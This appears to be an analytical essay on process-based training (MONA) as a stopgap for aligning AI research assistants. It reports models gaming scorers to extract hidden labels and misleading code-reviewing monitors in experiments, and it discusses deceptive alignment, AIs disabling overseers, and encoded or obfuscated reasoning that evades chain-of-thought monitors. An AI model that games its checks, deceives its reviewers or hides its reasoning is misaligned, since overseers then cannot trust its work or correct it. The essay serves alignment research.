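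Ngo replied with the example of a berry-picking robot. If the overseer approves whatever she expects to produce more berries, the robot will learn to acquire power, because power helps it get berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the robot trying to take over the world. Ngo said that a designer who noticed the same thing could add a penalty to an ordinary reward, so approval has no advantage there. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought a takeover would need many separate approvals that all happened to favour it. Ngo denied that they were separate, because the overseer would base each one on the same forecast of berries.

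Shah traced the disagreement to whether people can judge an action in any way other than by estimating its consequences. He thought they could if the overseer was more intelligent than the AI, perhaps because other AIs were helping her. If the AI was more intelligent than the overseer, he didn't expect short-sighted training to be much better than ordinary training at giving it the right goals. His defence therefore supports short-sighted training more as a stopgap for early systems than as a permanent method.

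Farquhar and colleagues also concede that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them. A system rewarded for single steps may still act consistently over many, just as a language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph. They warn too that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged. For instance, an eager-to-please model might choose an easy safety test to help the researcher's project succeed.

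Current models already carry out multi-step cheats, so the ability to plan isn't far off. Overseers still have some protection if a model needs to write its plan down, because they can read its notes. They lose that protection once the model can work out the same plan again at every step from the state of the project alone.

### An overseer who can no longer judge

All of these replies assume an overseer who can tell good steps from bad ones. That assumption stopped holding in Go in 2016, when a move by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating AlphaGo's moves in advance would have scored that one poorly.

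Overseers who are out of their depth favour familiar methods, clear charts and confident explanations. MONA doesn't remove the AI's incentive to supply these, so the AI would learn to do so. This is worse than scoring at random, which would teach the AI little and probably do little harm.

An overseer might instead approve proposals because similar ones had worked before, as people naturally do with a trusted adviser. Her approval would then depend on results again, and she would start to favour whatever had seemed to work, including hacks she hadn't noticed.

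If she has AI assistants, this should happen later. Christiano expects an AI supervisor to improve along with the AI it supervises if both learn from the same data. He finds one case difficult, in which the AI making the plan implicitly understands what the plan will lead to, but the supervising AI doesn't use that knowledge when it answers questions.

This danger depends on how capable the AI is relative to its overseers. A team of specialists with good tools might be able to supervise an AI somewhat more capable than any of its members. A company with one tired reviewer for every thousand proposals might be unable to supervise the same AI.

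### Which failures would give a warning

Byrnes describes gradual and sudden failures as two ends of a spectrum. The difference matters for a stopgap because developers need time to notice that the stopgap is failing and switch to something else.

Overselling should be visible early, because weak systems will do it crudely. Developers can measure how much gets past the overseer by having a panel spend ten times as long as the overseer did on a sample of approved steps. If the panel finds serious flaws in 4 out of 200 proposals in spring and 16 out of 200 in autumn, the developers can shorten the steps or bring in better reviewers. The same test would show whether an overseer is beginning to fall behind the AI. The test stops working once the AI's mistakes are too subtle for the panel as well, and the number of flaws found may then fall while the problem gets worse. A bad alignment result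 that passed review could also go unnoticed until someone relied on it.

A misgeneralized goal may go undetected, because while the goal and the overseer's approval favour the same steps, even a perfect audit would find nothing wrong with those steps. Whether people get a warning later depends largely on the order in which the AI's abilities develop. If it acquired long-term aims while it was still bad at judging its chances of success, it would probably make clumsy attempts to pursue them that people could catch. If it could already tell that an attempt would fail, it would wait, and the first attempt anyone saw might be one that succeeded. Penalising the clumsy attempts could also teach it to wait.

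Christiano has suggested looking for this pattern in the laboratory. Researchers would create a setting in which a sufficiently capable AI could disable its overseer, then test increasingly capable models in it. If the weaker models behaved well and a stronger one disabled the overseer, with no failed attempts in between, that would be a clear warning. He acknowledged that deceptive alignment might also arise without first appearing in the laboratory. Such tests have become harder to interpret since he proposed them in 2022, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

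Without a reliable warning, developers would have to stop using the method before their systems became capable of a sudden betrayal. Byrnes thinks that capability depends largely on how much hidden thinking an AI does between judgments. He worries more about an AI thinking for an hour with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the web than about a single pass through GPT-4, but he doesn't know where between them the danger begins.

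## Whether restricted systems could do useful alignment research

Limiting an AI's hidden thinking would make it less useful, but Byrnes expects the training to make the AI much less capable even if it works exactly as intended and the AI can think without a time limit. This is because an overseer can't always recognise that an idea is useful before anyone has tried it.

### What an overseer can fail to recognise

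In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, perhaps because the AI noticed weeks ago that one joint in the wing would fail if the bolts were slightly brittle. But an auditor who hasn't worked on the project would need to know a lot about the design and about metallurgy to see why the email matters.

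An AI trained this way proposes whatever would score best in an audit, whether or not it helps to build the plane, so it isn't enough for her to confirm that the question is reasonable. To steer the AI towards the useful email, she has to be able to pick that email out of 1,000 or even a million similar ones, which might ask about the bolts' coating, thread or delivery date. Suppose only one of 1,000 emails would advance the project, and she always gives it top marks but mistakenly gives top marks to 2% of the others. About 20 useless emails would then score as well as the useful one, and an AI choosing at random among the top scorers would send the useful one about one time in 20. If only one of a million emails were useful, the AI would send it about one time in 20,000.

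The auditor could do better by studying the project in more depth. But Byrnes thinks she would eventually have to redo much of the work herself, and that until she did, the project would go worse than if she had run it alone.

His next example is about gathering information. An AI working on a lidar unit says it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. It may already know the answer and have learned that buying official documents looks responsible. She can ask herself whether she would be unsure, but the AI has read things she hasn't. Process-based training therefore rewards questions that look likely to clear up the AI's confusion, whether or not they would. Outcome-based training doesn't have this problem, because a pointless purchase doesn't improve the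 final result. The problem would be serious in research, which consists largely of working out what one doesn't know and finding an efficient way to learn it.

The AI would also lose good moves that people can't follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Byrnes thought long audits with AI assistance would recover some but not all of these moves. He worried that his objections had good counter-arguments he hadn't tried hard enough to find.

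### Whether judging is easier than producing

One counter-argument is that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. In the bolt example, the AI could attach a note about the weak joint and point to the calculation behind it. The auditor could check the calculation in an hour without having designed the wing, and most of the other emails would have no such calculation. Approval could therefore train an AI to do better work than its overseer, although the AI would also have reason to oversell its notes.

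Research proposals seem to be harder to judge than calculations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the team kept only judgments described as strong. Even so, estimated agreement among researchers was just 77% over 92 pairs (guessing would give 50%). Claude Fable 5 predicted the researchers' preferences with 60% accuracy.

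An overseer in process-based training has to make the same kind of judgment. Even the 77% may overstate how good researchers' judgment is, because they can agree when they share the same mistaken tastes, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have worked. The score of 60% suggests that an overseer couldn't yet rely on an AI assistant to judge which research is worth doing, even if it could check the details.

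Approval may be a poor substitute for outcomes, but as Stuhlmüller and Byun point out, alignment research and long-term policy often have no outcomes to train on. In those cases, a developer loses nothing directly by training on approval instead. It could still be at an indirect disadvantage, because a competitor could train on outcomes in programming and mathematics and hope that the ability carried over.

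Byrnes's case also assumes an AI that learns mostly by trial and error, as he thinks a human brain does. Such an AI would have to learn much of what to propose from audits. A language model has already learned from human writing what engineers usually ask their suppliers. Its shortlist would therefore be much better than 1,000 random emails, at least until training made it drift towards whatever auditors overrate.

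Byrnes conceded in 2023 that this kind of training might not make the AIs of the time less capable, and might even make them more capable, because they weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. That is less reassuring now that models can run research projects for days and change course when an experiment fails.

### Whether good research requires dangerous habits

Soares's objection would apply even if the overseer were excellent. In his debate with Karnofsky about imitating the researcher Alice, he argued that important research requires dangerous habits. These habits, which *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* calls "convergent instrumental subgoals", include gaining resources and avoiding being switched off.

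Karnofsky and Soares agreed that if developers push AIs to do creative things that humans can't, and reward them mostly for results, the AIs will learn these habits and will learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that overseers would catch. Both wanted an AI that could produce new insights and challenge existing approaches, not just a coding assistant. Karnofsky thought some realistic training methods might produce one safely, but Soares thought almost nobody was taking the difficulty seriously.

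The danger arises only if research needs these habits and a model learns them well before it learns to avoid harm reliably. If training somehow failed to instil them, Soares expected the model to work without direction. After decoding many neurons, it might decode the first one again instead of asking, as Alice would, how they all fit together. Such a model would be about as useful as Heath's agent, which avoided cheating but seldom did what the designers wanted.

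An alignment researcher who commented on the debate gave an example of the kind of thinking Soares probably had in mind. The researcher spent several weeks trying to prove that certain probability distributions must take a particular form, realised that they don't, and then asked why the result had seemed worth having and how else to get the same benefit. Suppose an AI that is trying to make systems accept human correction discovers that the task is impossible as originally formulated. If it then asks what it really wanted and how else to get it, it will tend to look for loopholes, and it is most likely to find them where its own goals differ from its developers'. The researcher gave this argument less weight than Soares did, and thought that research depends more on finding partial models that work.

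Karnofsky doubted that research needs so much self-examination. He could imagine an AI that was foolish in many ways and never revised its goals, yet did arbitrarily good alignment research. He also thought a realistic amount of training might teach a model not to do anything egregious.

Soares said his confidence came largely from an imagined game in which one player describes how a trained model might go wrong, and the other names something in its training data that would have corrected it. Soares and Karnofsky each expected to win. Karnofsky found the argument more reasonable after their discussion, and said that someone who studied it in more detail might become 70% confident in it. If he came to think that the imagined training had at most a 10% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would conclude that developers couldn't count on luck and needed a major advance, for instance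 in reading a model's internal state.

They did agree on evidence that might settle the matter. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of early 2023 became the main contributors to respectable alignment papers while remaining silly in other ways. The papers would have to show that the AI was really working on the problem and hadn't just found a trick. Karnofsky would change his own mind if AIs often led scientific work good enough for *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he considered much of the alignment work that others admire hopeless.

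The dispute matters for process-based training because an overseer who rewards good research also rewards the habits that produce it. If Soares is right, removing those habits would also remove the ability to do the research.

### Which parts of alignment research people can check

An overseer may be better at judging some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a model's score on a single measure, such as how often it flatters users. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people judge an experiment by its design and by whether the explanation fits the data. Carlsmith's examples of this kind include the MONA experiments. He calls the rest "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes identifying new threats,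 clarifying what an agent is and making the overall case that a system is safe.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for decades. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he assumes that making superintelligence safe will require some advances of this kind.

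Experimental work could also help people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether a debate between two AIs helps those readers notice the errors. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. An AI that was good only at experiments could run many such tests, which suits a stopgap meant to prepare something better.

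Carlsmith also points out that people judge work partly by who produced it. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Approval-based training might justify a little of this trust in a model, because it never rewards the model for planting a flaw in one experiment to improve a later one.

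*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that training on human feedback favours errors that reviewers miss. Another is that some errors may be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer might never think to check for this, even though it is easy to fix.

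Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge, and some may not be. Someone still has to decide how much an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next model a company will release. Bowkis and colleagues add that an overall assessment can be badly wrong even when every study behind it is sound.

They imagine ten studies that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the model is secretly pursuing its own aims. A safe model would pass every study, and a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of danger to about 0.01%. But if their shared theory means that a model passing one study would pass them all, ten passes provide no more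 evidence than one, and the chance is still about 5%. An overseer who checked each study separately could correctly approve all ten without noticing that they depend on the same theory.

Process-based training sacrifices the least performance, compared with outcome-based training, where overseers are least reliable. In conceptual research, it sacrifices almost nothing because there are few outcomes to learn from, but overseers' approval is also weak evidence that the work is right. On tasks with a clear score, overseers can check the result easily, but outcome-based training has its biggest advantage. Experimental science lies in between, and a restricted system would probably be most useful there.

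### What AI researchers have achieved so far

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one. People might one day face a similar problem when supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. For example, if the weaker model got 60% of answers right and training on correct labels would have led to 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean that the strong model got about 65% right.

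In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The AIs, which worked in separate sandboxes but shared code and findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried one of the AIs' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

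The AIs also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. One changed its answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Each submission would look ordinary to an overseer who saw it alone. Others were supposed to learn from the weak teacher but instead ran code to see whether it worked. The team detected and disqualified these entries, but new hacks kept appearing after it patched the old ones.

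A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assigned teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The teams had up to 48 hours per problem to design training methods for small open models. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the AIs had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

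The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the AIs' best method beat the best human idea on each. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. The comparison gave the AIs an advantage, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AIs could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. All ten of the AIs' winning methods also lowered the models' scores for following detailed instructions, in some cases by about 12 points, which was within the margin of error that the check allowed.

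These results support Byrnes's concern about judging ideas in advance. Wen and colleagues found that their AIs succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and that many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. An overseer scoring those ideas beforehand would probably have rewarded the wrong ones. The researchers say they could understand and verify the AIs' solutions in far less time than inventing them would have taken. But they had the test results, which an overseer in process-based training would not have.

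Limits on action seem to have reduced performance much less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an AI had to describe each method in a short paper before it saw any results. A separate AI monitor then had to read and approve the code before training could begin. The monitor judged only whether the method followed the rules, not whether it was promising. The AIs still did well under these limits. In single runs on the flattery problem, cutting off internet access made no detectable difference, while removing a prepared survey of earlier research lowered performance by almost nine percentage points. This gives some support to Byrnes's suggestion of a sealed workspace with a saved copy of the web, though one run of each kind isn't much evidence.

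The team also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the narrower job of improving the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could only create training data, not change the training method. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The team didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

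Advance approval also gave the AIs a new way to cheat, by misleading the reviewer. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those 39 the AI tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Most of the others involved rerunning the same method, hoping for a lucky score. No attempt to mislead the reviewer reached the top three on any problem. Chen and colleagues warn that their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more reward-seeking model might be better at it.

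A restricted system might not have been able to do the same work. Anthropic trains its models partly on automatically graded tasks, and nobody appears to have published how much of their research skill comes from this. Freedom in how they work also seems to matter. In early trials, Wen and colleagues made AIs follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, and these AIs did worse than those without one. AIs that could choose their own approach tended to run a quick, small experiment before committing to a larger one. Byrnes expects approval-based training to reward this kind of information-gathering badly.

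However, process-based training only keeps results out of the reward. A restricted system could still propose an experiment, read the result once someone had run it, and use what it learned in its next proposal. The AIs in both experiments improved in much the same way. In the August experiment, each attempt began in a fresh session, and lessons carried over through written notes and a shared leaderboard. A model trained on approval could therefore run the same kind of search, though perhaps with less skill. To test this, developers could train two copies of one base model, one on approval and one on outcomes, and give both the same research problems.

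The experiments also don't settle the argument between Soares and Karnofsky. AIs have now produced alignment methods that beat the proposals of experienced people, without any disaster. But both teams chose problems with clear scores, and Soares could reasonably say that raising a score isn't the kind of research he meant. The models have also had much more reinforcement learning than those Karnofsky was thinking of in 2023. And an AI that extracts hidden labels from a scoring system is, in a small way, removing an obstacle to its goal.

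### Which tasks would suit a step-by-step overseer

The table divides alignment research into six kinds of work. It assumes an overseer who knows the field and has enough time to read each proposal properly.

| Task | What she could judge in advance | What training on outcomes would add |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Whether the code does what it should and stays within its limits | Fewer bugs, because automatic tests give quick feedback |
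| Searching for a method that raises a score | Whether the method is honest and safe, but often not whether it will work | A great deal, because results are cheap and plentiful |
| Looking for failures in a model | Whether a suspected failure would matter and how to confirm it | A more persistent search, with a temptation to exploit the definition of a failure |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Most of it, apart from subtle choices of data and measurement | Some improvement, where later experiments test the interpretation |
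| Developing concepts and identifying threats | Mainly whether the argument persuades her | Very little, because no result settles the question in time |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe | Each piece of evidence, but not easily how the pieces fit together | Very little, because the outcome of a mistake could be a catastrophe |

A restricted system looks most useful for writing code, looking for failures and designing experiments. An overseer can check much of this work without waiting to see where it leads, and developers could use much more of it. Developers could also have the system try to improve scores, as long as people or a separate program ran the tests and the system couldn't reach the answers. The system would probably be slower than one trained on outcomes, so developers would have to decide whether avoiding some of the cheating was worth the delay.

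For conceptual work, an overseer could treat the AI's arguments as suggestions and give more weight to those that lead to an experiment. She would have to avoid rewarding an argument for being elaborate, since she has no result to check her judgment against.

Deciding whether a new model is safe is the job people would have to keep longest, and they could soon have more AI-written studies than they can read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI periodically replace many studies with a few new ones that contain their main lessons. Developers could score the new studies by whether a second AI, given only those, can predict the conclusions of the originals. Reviewers could then check a few studies properly instead of skimming hundreds, although a mistake shared by all the originals could survive in the new ones.

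## Whether control measures or weaker models would be a better use of the effort

A developer could also train an AI researcher on outcomes and rely on other protections. One option is control measures, which are safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI is trying to cause it. The developer could instead use a weaker model that is less able to do harm, or keep testing its models for bad aims and retraining the ones that fail. All of these compete with process-based training for the same researchers and computing power.

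### What control measures can do

Developers who rely on control measures assume the worst about a model's motives and arrange its permissions and supervision so that it can't do serious damage. Process-based training is meant to influence what the model learns to do. Limits on action can serve both purposes, as when the research assistant can't open other teams' files.

Restricted training could make control easier. In the loan experiment, ordinary training taught a model to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries because this led to higher reward at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that MONA, by removing such rewards, might make models easier to control by keeping them from learning encoded reasoning, which monitors can't read. Smaller steps also give a reviewer less to check at a time, and an AI that can only make proposals has fewer chances to do harm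 before someone checks its work.

A developer may get no credit for this kind of training in a formal safety assessment. Tests of control measures replace the real model with a deliberately hostile one, so they ignore whatever good its training did, as Shah explained in the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a guide to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals. Only restrictions that stay in place after training would count. Better training is still worth having in case the safeguards have a gap that the tests missed.

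Control measures also don't improve an AI's research. An assistant that can't escape or steal anything can still pick an easy dataset to make a safety method look successful. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers have to solve reward hacking before they can safely automate alignment research. A company that relied only on control measures might run a dishonest assistant without a security breach, but it would still have to decide which of the assistant's findings to believe.

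A weaker model helps a little more with this, because its tricks should be easier to spot. It would also be worse at research, so it is better suited to routine work, such as cleaning data, than to finding new methods.

### The risk of rewarding written reasoning

Some forms of process-based training could weaken a safeguard that developers already use. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and another AI can read it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often works. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the results of later layers can reach earlier layers only through the text the model writes, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through that text. People can usually follow it because the model learned to write from human language,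 and models about to cheat have written things as plain as "Let's hack".

Purely outcome-based training rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. If developers score the reasoning too, a model that intends to cheat can score higher by leaving that intention out of its reasoning. Shah recalls that many people at OpenAI wanted to avoid process-based training for this reason. He says that perhaps five to ten people out of thousands at Google DeepMind favoured it on safety grounds.

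The two groups partly had different methods in mind. What matters is which text the overseer scores:

| What the overseer scores | Where it comes up | Pressure on the model's private reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Every line of reasoning | Process supervision in mathematics, when developers use the grader for training | Direct |
| The proposal and the AI's answers to questions about its thinking | Karnofsky's audits | Direct if the auditors also score the reasoning itself, otherwise indirect |
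| The proposal and an explanation written for the overseer | An option in MONA | Indirect, though the explanation itself is under direct pressure |
| The proposal alone | The strictest form of process-based training | Indirect |

Suppose the research assistant writes in its private reasoning that a safety test is too easy, but that the overseer likes good news. It then proposes the test. If the overseer scores the reasoning, she will give it a low score, and the assistant may learn to propose the same test without writing down why. If she scores only the proposal, she may score it too highly, but the reasoning stays in the record, where a separate monitor can find it. The monitor's findings must then stay out of the reward, or the assistant may still learn to leave out its reasons.

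Even the strictest form isn't entirely safe. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's final answers to look good may also affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both. The warning applies to MONA too, since it rewards proposals for looking good to an overseer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) tested the effect and found that training only on outputs can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

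Outcome-based training has a similar weakness when the reward is wrong. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares models that learned to exploit flawed rewards on three tasks with matching models that didn't. A monitor reading the hacking models' reasoning flagged only 18% of their hacks on average. Outcome-based training therefore seems to keep reasoning most informative when the reward is accurate, which is also when developers least need process-based training.

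Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably accept reasoning that is slightly harder to monitor if process-based supervision greatly improved alignment. Roger, Shah and Lindner all co-wrote the paper, so some supporters and some critics of MONA share the preference for readable reasoning.

Keeping private reasoning out of the reward also takes careful engineering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an essay published by Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such accident. Redwood notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't depend much on readable reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning, but found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models. Process-based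 training would create more opportunities for this mistake, because overseers would score text at every step and could often judge it better if they saw the thinking behind it.

### Roger and Shah on where to spend the alignment tax

Shah's comments on the call for proposals led to a long exchange with Fabien Roger, who works at Anthropic. Shah was sad to see so little in the call about building AI that does what its developers intend. Among other things, he wanted research on making MONA competitive with ordinary training.

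Roger doubted that such research would change what companies do. He thought companies would find and adopt methods that made models more useful without help from safety researchers. They would reject a method that made models less useful, because the evidence that it reduced risk was weak. He had low confidence in this view and later said he had been at least partly wrong.

Shah answered that a company could use MONA in production almost immediately. His team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, though he expected approval to be harder to define for a real product. He saw no point in using it yet, because it had a downside and ordinary methods still aligned models well enough. Neither he nor Roger knew how large the downside was.

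Roger's main argument then was that MONA research could make a difference only if long-horizon problems were invisible. He thought it so obvious that short-horizon training prevents these problems that any company noticing them would shorten the horizon. He guessed that the typical AI a company might use to speed up its safety research twentyfold would have no invisible long-term reward hacking. He would advise the company to spend the alignment tax on control measures, or on using weaker models where possible.

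Suppose, to use invented numbers, that process-based training reduced the speed-up from twenty times to fifteen. The company could instead accept the same slowdown from giving routine jobs to a weaker model and monitoring the strong one more closely. Those precautions would help against bad aims from any source, including goal misgeneralization, which MONA doesn't address. If Roger's guess is right, the precautions are clearly the better choice. If it is wrong, the company still gets its fifteenfold speed-up, but some of the research is spoiled by cheating that control measures weren't designed to find.

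Shah replied that a problem can go unnoticed while the benefit of fixing it is easy to measure. He imagined a coding AI that learns to leave out error-checking because this makes programs respond faster. Its developers don't notice, and when the programs later fail, they blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. A second AI, trained with MONA, never learns to do this. The developers find that its code causes far fewer bugs and conclude that its work is better, even if they never find out why.

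Roger agreed this was plausible, and thought it would become much more likely once long-horizon failures began to appear in products. Companies might repair each failure separately without seeing the common cause, so he suggested that they disclose enough about their training for outsiders to recognise the pattern. Shah doubted this would work, because companies would have to be drastically more open. That would conflict with security and commercial secrecy unless only a very small group saw the information.

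Roger said he would reconsider his advice if MONA's alignment tax were tiny, or if there were decent evidence of invisible, long-term reward hacking with catastrophic consequences that MONA solved. He also wanted realistic demonstrations of when leaving out such a simple precaution leads to very bad results. He didn't expect to see this, but he was sympathetic to research that looked for it.

Shah gave no matching list, but his argument depends on two predictions that could fail. Developers might train good agents both ways and find no difference in the quality of their work, even months later. Or a company with no experience of MONA might switch to it during a crisis and find that it worked well straight away, which would remove his main reason for studying it early.

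The multi-step cheats discovered in 2026 don't settle the question. People noticed them, which fits Roger's guess. But Anthropic's published response was to repair tasks and add tests rather than shorten its training horizon. This is closer to what Shah expected, although repairing tasks may have been easier.

### Catching misaligned models with repeated audits

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, proposes another way to get through the same period. It is about early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Developers train a model by ordinary methods, including rewards for outcomes, and audit it for misalignment at several points. They use different kinds of audit, such as examining the model's internal workings and testing its behaviour under pressure. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier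 version and train it differently. They repeat this until the warnings stop, then keep monitoring the model once it is in use.

Control measures are meant to work no matter how misaligned a model is. Developers would use the audits to measure how misaligned it is and then fix the problem. The plan therefore depends on detecting misalignment, whereas MONA is designed to prevent multi-step hacks that an overseer would miss.

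Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. The breaches of 2026 revealed worse misalignment than the company's audits had found. They show that audits can miss misalignment in practice, even at a company that takes them seriously, though they don't refute Anthropic's claim, because better audits might have caught it.

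Anthropic also warns that each time developers reject a model and train another, they select slightly for models that can pass the tests. It thinks developers with excellent versions of all the audits it lists might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes.

The value of an audit also depends on how well the training works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits pass every aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the figure rises to 31% with the same audits. This example leaves out the risk that training adapts to the tests, which would raise both figures.

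Safer training and audits can therefore support each other. If process-based training raised the share of good attempts, developers would need fewer rounds and could put more trust in a pass. They could also keep process-based training in reserve until an audit found signs of multi-step cheating, then retrain the model with a shorter horizon instead of repairing only the task where the cheating appeared.

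The bumpers plan is a stopgap too. Anthropic expects it to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people, because such systems may be harder to align with existing methods and may get past the audits in ways no human tester thought of. Anthropic hopes that early AI systems that do research will have sped up safety work by then.

### Practising before the method is needed

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended studying process-based training right away but did not recommend using it yet. In a discussion of their work that year, they said developers probably wouldn't want to use their method, MONA, because there was little serious reward hacking at the time. Their paper advises developers to improve monitoring and detection first.

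Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They say MONA may be necessary, though not sufficient, once developers must assume they will miss some important hacks or be unable to correct them.

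Shah has since become somewhat more open to using MONA. Asked in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours whether companies might soon apply it to their leading models, he said it was plausible if multi-step reward hacking became a big problem. He also guessed that it would make current models more capable, because an overseer can praise the tests and criticise the code separately instead of giving one final score. This would need much more human input. His team's paper doesn't test his guess about capability.

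Shah argues for starting research early because a company that first tried MONA in the middle of a crisis would probably do it badly. It would be comparing a clumsy first attempt with ordinary training that its engineers had refined for years, and might abandon the method for the wrong reason. He thinks the largest open question is how to provide approval that trains a capable model. In 2025 he didn't believe anyone had tried to answer it.

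Roger reasonably objected to much of this work because he expected a company to do better by designing feedback for its specific task than by studying methods that researchers had tried on toy problems. His objection applies to further work on small puzzles, but not to practice on realistic tasks, where overseers would learn to score unfinished research.

Shah acknowledged that such practice needs large models, the software to train them and a lot of computing power, so companies are better placed to do it and a grant-maker would get fewer papers for its money. He still thought academics and nonprofits should attempt some of it, because together they are much bigger than the companies.

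Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its 2025 call for proposals, which covered 21 research areas. *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) marks the funder's favourite topics with a star, including tests of control measures. It does not list process-based training as a separate area.

Prioritizing control was sensible, and Shah's views give some support for it. According to Wiblin, Shah counts Redwood Research's work on control among the most useful research from outside the companies. Shah and Farquhar expect their team to rely on control next if models' reasoning stops being readable. Control measures also cover more of the ways a model could turn out badly, and developers can add them without retraining the model.

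A small share of the money would still be well spent on process-based training, because few people have tested it and a handful of experiments could be very informative. A company could train two coding agents, one with MONA and one without, and count the bugs traced to each over the following year. This would measure the alignment tax and might reveal the hidden harm in Shah's example. Shah has also proposed combining MONA with AI help for the overseer on a hard, multi-step task that has no reliable score, which is much closer to alignment research than coding is. If the tax were a few per cent, Roger's first condition would be met. If it were half of the agent's useful work, a developer would need strong evidence of hidden cheating before choosing MONA over control measures or a weaker model.

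## How long the window would last

Halving an agent's useful work would also delay the point at which it became worth using. AI would keep improving and eventually become too capable for the restrictions to keep it safe. A stopgap can only help between those two points, so its value depends on how far apart they are in capability and how quickly AI gets from one to the other.

### A formula for the window

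Suppose a single number measured an AI's ability, and usefulness rose in proportion to it. Let $U$ be the ability at which a system becomes useful enough to matter, and $F$ the ability at which the safeguards fail. If ability doubles every $d$ months, the window lasts

$$d \times \log_2(F/U) \text{ months}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings between $U$ and $F$. If a restriction divides usefulness by $k$, a system needs $k$ times the ability to do the same work. The window therefore opens at $kU$ instead of $U$, $d \times \log_2 k$ months later. The restriction lengthens the window only if it also raises $F$ by more than a factor of $k$.

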